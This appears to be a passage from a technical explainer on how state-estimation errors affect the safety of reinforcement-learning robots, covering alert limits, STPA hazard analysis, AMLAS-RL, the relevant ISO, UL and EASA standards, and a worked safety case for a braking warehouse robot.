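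With a learned policy, training also determines how large an estimation error the machine can tolerate. The braking robot's limit of 0.50 m depends on its learned threshold of 1.5 m, which may vary with the situation. The limit of 1.25 m at 1 m/s applies only if the robot still brakes at 1.5 m. If it has learned to save time by braking at 0.7 m when it drives slowly, the limit is only 0.45 m. The protection level of 0.68 m then exceeds this limit, so slowing down has not made the estimate safe to use.

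Retraining a policy can unintentionally change its alert limit. In the earlier examples, policies trained with different amounts of noise learned to brake at 1.48 m, 1.65 m or 1.95 m, which gives alert limits of 0.48 m, 0.65 m and 0.95 m at 2 m/s. If an engineer replaced the most cautious policy with the least cautious one and kept the old limit of 0.95 m, the monitor would accept a protection level of 0.83 m for a robot that can tolerate only 0.48 m of error.

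A limit on estimation error sometimes has to specify the type of error as well as its size. In simulations by de Priester and colleagues, small random errors made vehicles waver and crash, but a constant offset of the same size would have sent them consistently to one side. Testing only constant offsets would therefore have made the policy look safe. Engineers cannot set such a limit for an end-to-end network that computes no distance estimate.

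The aviation tests suggest a way to find the limit. Applying them to a learned policy like this is an inference from the methods above, not an established procedure:

1. Divide the operating conditions into groups, for example by speed and type of obstacle.
2. In a simulator, add known errors to the policy's estimates. Use constant offsets, slowly growing errors and rapid noise, and cover the whole range of sizes up to the first accidents and beyond.
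3. Set the alert limit for each group below the smallest error of any type that caused an accident.
4. Repeat the tests whenever the policy changes.

The limit from such tests is less certain than one from geometry, because accidents can still occur at errors below it. The total accident probability is at most the integrity risk plus the probability of an accident while the error is within the limit. An engineer can save effort on the second part in the way that Blanch and colleagues do. If errors between 0.3 m and 0.5 m occur in only 1 in 1,000 approaches, an accident rate below 1% at those sizes adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the total. About 300 runs without an accident are enough to show that the rate is below 1%. Small errors occur in nearly every approach, so showing that they add equally little takes about 300,000 runs. A reachability analysis like that of Dong and colleagues could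 replace some of these runs by proving that every error up to a certain size is safe from a given start.

An engineer can also make the limit independent of the policy. Suppose separate software brakes fully once the estimate falls to 1.85 m at 2 m/s, whatever the policy proposes. The robot can then tolerate an overestimate of 0.85 m, just above its protection level of 0.83 m. A retrained policy could brake earlier but never later, so the limit would remain valid. The drawback is that the robot would stop at least 0.85 m short of the obstacle whenever its estimate was perfect. As with safety filters, steering is harder to handle this way than braking, and the engineer would still have to test how the policy steers when its estimate is wrong.

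## Putting estimation quality into a safety case

Error limits and test results can show that a robot is safe only after someone has connected them and checked that they cover the ways the robot could do harm. Engineers do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

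### Hazard analysis

A safety case usually starts with a hazard analysis, because tests can cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Older methods mostly look for components that could fail. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even if no component has failed, as in the Tempe crash, where the car's sensors were working.

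STPA has five steps. For the braking robot they look like this:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury or damage. The hazard is that the robot is closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance.
2. Draw the control structure. The rangefinder sends readings to the estimator, the estimator sends a distance to the policy, and the policy commands the brakes.
3. List the unsafe control actions. A command can be missing, come in the wrong situation, come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time.
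4. Work out why each unsafe action could occur.
5. Write requirements that prevent it.

State information matters most in step 4. In STPA, every controller has a *process model*, which represents the thing it controls. If this model is wrong, a controller can give an unsafe command even when it responds correctly to the model. The braking robot's process model is its estimated distance to the obstacle.

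| Braking command | When it is unsafe | How a wrong picture could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | An obstacle is within the stopping distance | The tracker has lost a person behind a shelf |
| Wrong situation | A forklift is less than 2 m behind | A reflection looks like an obstacle, and no sensor faces backwards |
| Too late | The true distance is already below 1.0 m | Delay, offset and noise add up to more than 0.50 m |
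| Ends too soon | The robot is still moving towards the obstacle | The tracker switches from the obstacle to the wall behind it |

The late command leads to the alert limit of 0.50 m at 2 m/s, a requirement the earlier calculations already supplied. The forklift shows that the robot also needs information about what is behind it, a requirement that no study of distance errors would have produced. The situation in the last row cannot occur with the current policy, which keeps braking until the robot stops, but a retrained policy might release the brakes early.

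The analysis is harder if one network handles both estimation and control, because an engineer cannot separate it into an estimator and a control rule. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into phases and test the trained policy in each one under a grid of disturbances. The sensor disturbances are random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, blockage of up to half the field of view, and delays of up to five frames. The grid also includes slow or noisy motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles.

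At the braking robot's 20 frames a second, a delay of five frames adds 0.50 m to the estimated distance, which is the whole safety margin. The grid therefore covers delay well, but it does not test for constant offset, slow drift or confusion between two objects, so an engineer would have to add them. The number of tests also grows quickly. Six levels each of noise, blockage and delay make 216 combinations, which at 300 runs each is about 65,000 runs. For each combination, 300 runs are enough to show a failure rate below 1% if none fails.

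The team's example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. They tested how often it got past one tree, apparently with 20 flights at each wind speed. It succeeded every time in calm air and in a light breeze, in 95% of flights at 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of flights.

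Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. One flight in 20 failed at that wind speed, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The drone also came closer than 0.25 m to the tree in calm air, and the team had defined coming that close as a hazard.

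The paper gives no results for noise, blocked views or delay. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, an earlier set of slides (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), lists similar sensor tests, also without results. It does report that retraining with wind raised the success rate from 55% to 95%. The method can evidently find a weakness and help to correct it, but nobody has yet published results showing this for poor state information.

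### From requirements to evidence

A hazard analysis produces requirements, and the developers then need evidence that the policy meets them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this called AMLAS-RL, adapted from AMLAS, an existing method for other kinds of machine learning. Each of AMLAS-RL's six stages produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If a requirement is not met, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

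Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. It should also avoid an obstacle and spend little time in eight unsafe zones. The vehicle receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle. They assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and they report no tests with sensor errors. The last column of the table lists what a developer would have to add for a vehicle with imperfect sensors.

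| Stage | In the vehicle example | Evidence on state information to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% | The hazards that wrong, late or missing ranges could cause, and the conditions in which the sensors have to work |
| 2. Safety requirements | The team passes the same requirements on to the engineers unchanged | A limit on the range error at each speed, including how long an error may last |
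| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and independent verification, with objects in random positions | Errors recorded from the physical sensors, in their original order, and a check that the simulator reproduces them |
| 4. Model learning | Train for 500 episodes, then run 1,000 tests | A record of the simulated sensor faults, and test results for each type |
| 5. Model verification | Another 750 tests, and a Markov chain fitted to 5,000 runs | Sensor faults that the developers did not choose, and an error model inside the Markov chain |
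| 6. Deployment | Observe whole deliveries and log the events that lead to a failure | Logs of each estimate, its age and any alarms, with independent measurements for comparison |

In stage 5, a separate team tests the vehicle with a plan that the developers have not seen. For every two random trials, the team runs one test that starts the vehicle close to the obstacle, 0.2 to 0.3 m away.

| | Internal tests | Verification, random starts | Verification, near the obstacle | Markov chain |
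|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle appears to meet all three requirements until it is tested from starting points near the obstacle, where it misses the targets for reaching the goal and for time in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to stage 3. This result is a good argument for targeted tests, which matter even more when sensors are imperfect. The vehicle counts as having collided at 0.1 m from the obstacle, so these starts leave it only 0.1 to 0.2 m of room, and a range error that would be harmless in the open could cause a crash.

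The passing results are less certain than they look. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so the true rate may well be below 60%. The developers would have needed about 626 successes to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 60%. Similarly, the 57.6% near the obstacle, from 250 trials, could have fallen below 60% by chance. The requirement limits time in unsafe zones to 20 steps per mission, but the tests report only an average. An average of 16 steps could mean that half the missions spent no time there and the other half spent 32 steps.

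The paper's formulas for the model checker also contain a mistake that would matter in a real safety case. They swap the vehicle's status codes, which are 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal. As printed, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions and success in at most 10%, so a vehicle that always crashed would pass. The printed reward is also wrong, because it subtracts a negative cost, which would add 10 points for each collision. The results suggest that the team's software used the intended versions. An engineer could catch both errors by testing the formulas on a vehicle that always crashes and confirming that it fails.

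### What standards and regulators require

Developers of cars and aircraft also have to follow standards and official guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has two relevant documents for road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, deals with vehicles that are dangerous although nothing has broken. It covers functions that rely on complex sensors and software for their awareness of the surroundings, and distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming:

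- An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap in what the designers asked for. The limits on when Uber's software could predict a crossing are an example.
- A *performance insufficiency* is a limit on what a component can do, as when low sun dazzles a camera.

The 2022 edition is still in force. ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

The newer document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs of an AI component and by systematic and random hardware errors. A late draft has clauses on metrics and thresholds, protective measures in the system's architecture, and data. The final document describes properties that developers can use to build a safety claim, but ISO notes that it does not cover the details of particular AI methods. Developers therefore still have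 to work out what such a claim requires of a reinforcement learning policy and its state estimates. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

A vehicle without a human supervisor needs a broader argument. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 21448 and the older standard for hardware and software failures as insufficient for highly automated cars, and adds two standards, one of which, UL 4600, requires a safety case. The current third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates based on its own condition and its ability to sense and interpret its surroundings, so the argument includes the sensors from the start. UL's 2022 edition revised the requirements for sensors and for object tracking, the function that failed in Tempe. UL also intends the standard for mining and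 farm vehicles and small drones, so it is the closest of these documents to the braking robot.

The most detailed public text on operating conditions comes from aviation. In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the learned component has to work. This includes conditions at the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and camera blur from vibration. The range for one condition may depend on another. For example, the braking robot's permitted speed could depend on how wet the floor is.

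EASA also asks for requirements on monitoring these conditions during operation, detecting inputs unlike those in training, recording data, and the component's interfaces. The training and test data need stated accuracy, resolution and origin. They also need "timeliness", meaning that they suit the period in which the system will operate. This does not limit the age of sensor readings, so a developer has to set that limit separately, most naturally in the interface requirements.

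These requirements are hard to satisfy completely. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA's guidance calls for evidence covering the entire operational design domain. Even eight conditions with five levels each make 390,625 combinations. Restricting where and when the machine operates can reduce the number. Torens and Gupta (2025) give the example of allowing flights only between 10 am and 2 pm. This limit is also easy to check, because a clock is more reliable than a detector for low sun.

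In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of this guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present, and accepted comments until 12 August. Binding rules are further behind. EASA's first proposal, published in November 2025, covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* argues that the existing rules give developers no adequate way to show that a reinforcement learning system complies.

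Regulators can already ask what a system should not be used for, whether its evidence includes abnormal conditions, and how the operator will detect deteriorating performance or changes in the data. EASA (2026) suggested these questions in a paper it presented to aviation authorities in September.

### A safety argument for the braking robot

The braking robot's engineer can now assemble the earlier results. The robot drives at 2 m/s and starts braking when the estimated distance is 1.5 m. Its software subtracts the distance driven since each reading, and a technician has measured and corrected the rangefinder's mounting offset.

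**Top claim.** In a particular warehouse corridor, the robot hits an obstacle in at most 3 of 100,000 approaches. The engineer divides this allowance among three causes:

| Cause of a collision | Collisions allowed per 100,000 approaches |
|---|---|
| The distance error exceeds 0.50 m and no timely warning comes | 1 |
| The policy fails although the error is within 0.50 m | 1 |
| The brakes fail, or the corridor is outside its operating conditions and nobody notices | 1 |

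Adding the three is valid even if the causes are related, because the chance that at least one occurs is never larger than the sum.

**Operating conditions.** The floor is dry, no direct sun reaches the sensor, and no people or other vehicles are in the corridor. The last condition is essential because a cart rolling at 0.5 m/s would use up the whole margin. Each condition needs a check. If somebody leaves the corridor door open on 1 in 1,000 approaches, and the engineer assumes a collision every time the robot drives on regardless, a door switch that misses 1% of these cases would use up the entire allowance in the last row. The switch therefore has to miss considerably fewer than 1%.

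At 2 m/s, the robot must not overestimate its distance to the obstacle by more than 0.50 m, the alert limit. With both corrections in place, the protection level is 0.43 m, which is 0.07 m below the limit.

The engineer has to show evidence that 0.43 m is a justified bound. The engineer can check the offset correction with a tape measure and the time stamps with an external clock, and can record approaches with a reference sensor to test whether the errors match the reported standard deviation of 0.10 m. The recordings have to include shiny and dark obstacles, because these can cause errors that last for a whole approach, which are more dangerous than brief ones.

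The weakest part is the assumption that very large errors are as rare as a bell curve predicts. Checking this directly would take about 300,000 approaches without an error above the bound. The engineer could instead assume a standard deviation of 0.12 m to allow for more frequent large errors. The protection level then rises to 0.51 m, just above the limit. Slowing the robot by 5%, to 1.9 m/s, is much more practical than running that many tests, and it raises the limit to 0.60 m, provided that the policy still brakes at 1.5 m.

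**Policy tolerance.** The engineer runs the simulator tests with added errors and confirms that the policy stops in time for every type of error up to 0.50 m. The engineer also states the exact version of the policy in the argument, because the result applies only to that version.

**Runtime response.** *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) proposes a general argument for learning systems that also suits this robot. At any time, the system must be operating safely, changing safely to another way of operating, or moving safely to a state in which it can do no harm. The robot drives on while its protection level is within the alert limit, and otherwise slows down until it is. In the earlier example, the standard deviation reached 0.51 m after five missing readings, which gives a protection level of about 2.2 m. The alert limit is at most 1.5 m, even at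 very low speed, so the robot has to stop.

An emergency stop is safe here only because no forklift is following, so this part of the argument depends on the door switch too. The engineer also has to test the stop by interrupting the readings at the worst moment, just before the robot should brake.

#### Counting the same margin twice

The safety case should list everything that uses the spare 0.07 m in one list and give the total, because changes that each fit within this margin can exceed it together. For example, a mechanic might use the margin to justify brakes that are 5% weaker than specified, which lengthen the stopping distance by 0.05 m, while a programmer uses it to justify time stamps that are up to 0.03 s wrong, which add 0.06 m to the estimate. Together, these changes need 0.11 m.

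Developers can also count the same evidence twice. If an engineer tunes the filter's noise settings on a set of recordings and then tests the filter on the same recordings, a good result is almost guaranteed. EASA asks developers to state how independent the training, validation and test data must be, and Imrie and colleagues keep the verification plan from the developers for a similar reason.

#### Shared causes

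A more serious error is to assume that redundant sensors fail independently. An engineer who multiplies two fault rates of 1 in 1,000 expects both rangefinders to be faulty in only one approach in a million. In the earlier example, low sun alone affected both in 1 in 10,000 approaches.

Low sun is a fairly obvious reason for two sensors to fail together, but they can also share a clock, a power supply, a mounting bracket, or a file that records their positions. Two neural networks that share training images can miss the same unusual obstacle. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as ultrasound, removes some of these causes but may still use the same clock.

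The same mistake can affect a safety filter. Suppose the policy fails to brake in 1 in 1,000 test approaches, and the filter fails to correct it in 1 in 1,000 tests of its own. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in a million. But if both use the same distance estimate, a single large overestimate can make both fail, and the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The engineer should claim the one-in-a-million figure only after testing both with the same wrong estimate. A bumper switch that cuts the motor adds less protection by this calculation, but it does not depend on the distance estimate.

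#### Who answers for the interface

An estimator and a policy can each meet their specifications and still be unsafe together. In an earlier example, the sensor delay made every estimate 0.30 m too long, and a policy trained with rapidly changing noise learned to brake at an estimated 1.54 m. The policy collided 0.8% of the time when it used a physical sensor with the same delay but with random errors that lasted for a whole approach. The sensor team could correctly say that these errors had a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the policy team that it had trained with that figure, but neither had written down how long an error could last.

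The written interface between the two should therefore specify at least:

- the point on the robot from which the estimator measures the distance
- the age of the reading, and which component corrects for it
- the size and duration of the errors, and the conditions in which they grow
- the signal for a missing reading, and what the policy does when it receives one

The second item can go wrong in two ways. If both components correct for the delay, the robot stops 0.30 m too early, which only wastes space. If each team believes the other has corrected for it, the robot loses 0.30 m of its margin.

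One named person should be responsible for this interface and have the authority to reject a change to either component. The estimator's supplier cannot take this role because the tolerable error depends on the policy, and the policy team cannot take it without data on the sensor. In most projects, the engineer responsible for the complete robot is the natural choice. An end-to-end network has no such interface, so that engineer has to test the whole chain from raw sensor data to braking.

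#### When to reopen the argument

Bragg and Habli point out that a safety case remains valid only as long as its predictions about the system hold. The engineer can list in advance the changes that would make this one invalid:

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New rangefinder or mounting | Offset, noise, fault rates and shared causes | Sensor recordings and the protection level |
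| New estimator software | Delay correction and reported uncertainty | Credibility tests, and policy tests if errors now last longer |
| Retrained policy | Alert limit, and the sensor data if the robot now drives differently | Tests with added errors |
| Worn brakes or a heavier load | Stopping distance | Braking tests and the alert limit |
| New lighting, floor or traffic | Operating conditions | The hazard analysis, and then whatever it affects |

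The safety case also depends on the brakes, which are easy to forget because they are not part of the estimation system. If they become 10% weaker, the stopping distance at 2 m/s grows to 1.11 m and the alert limit falls to 0.39 m. The protection level of 0.43 m then exceeds the alert limit, even though the sensor, estimator and policy have not changed.

Some problems develop without any deliberate change, so the operator also needs a warning before an accident happens. A short-range sensor on the front bumper can provide one by measuring the gap between the stopped robot and the obstacle. If the error lasts for the whole approach, a gap of less than 0.20 m means that the robot overestimated the distance by more than 0.30 m. With a standard deviation of 0.10 m, this should happen about 1.4 times in 1,000 approaches. Six such stops in 1,000 would have a probability of only about 0.3% by chance,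 which would be reason enough to take the robot out of service and look for the cause. The measurement also reveals constant offsets, which the filter's own consistency tests miss, and brakes that are wearing out.
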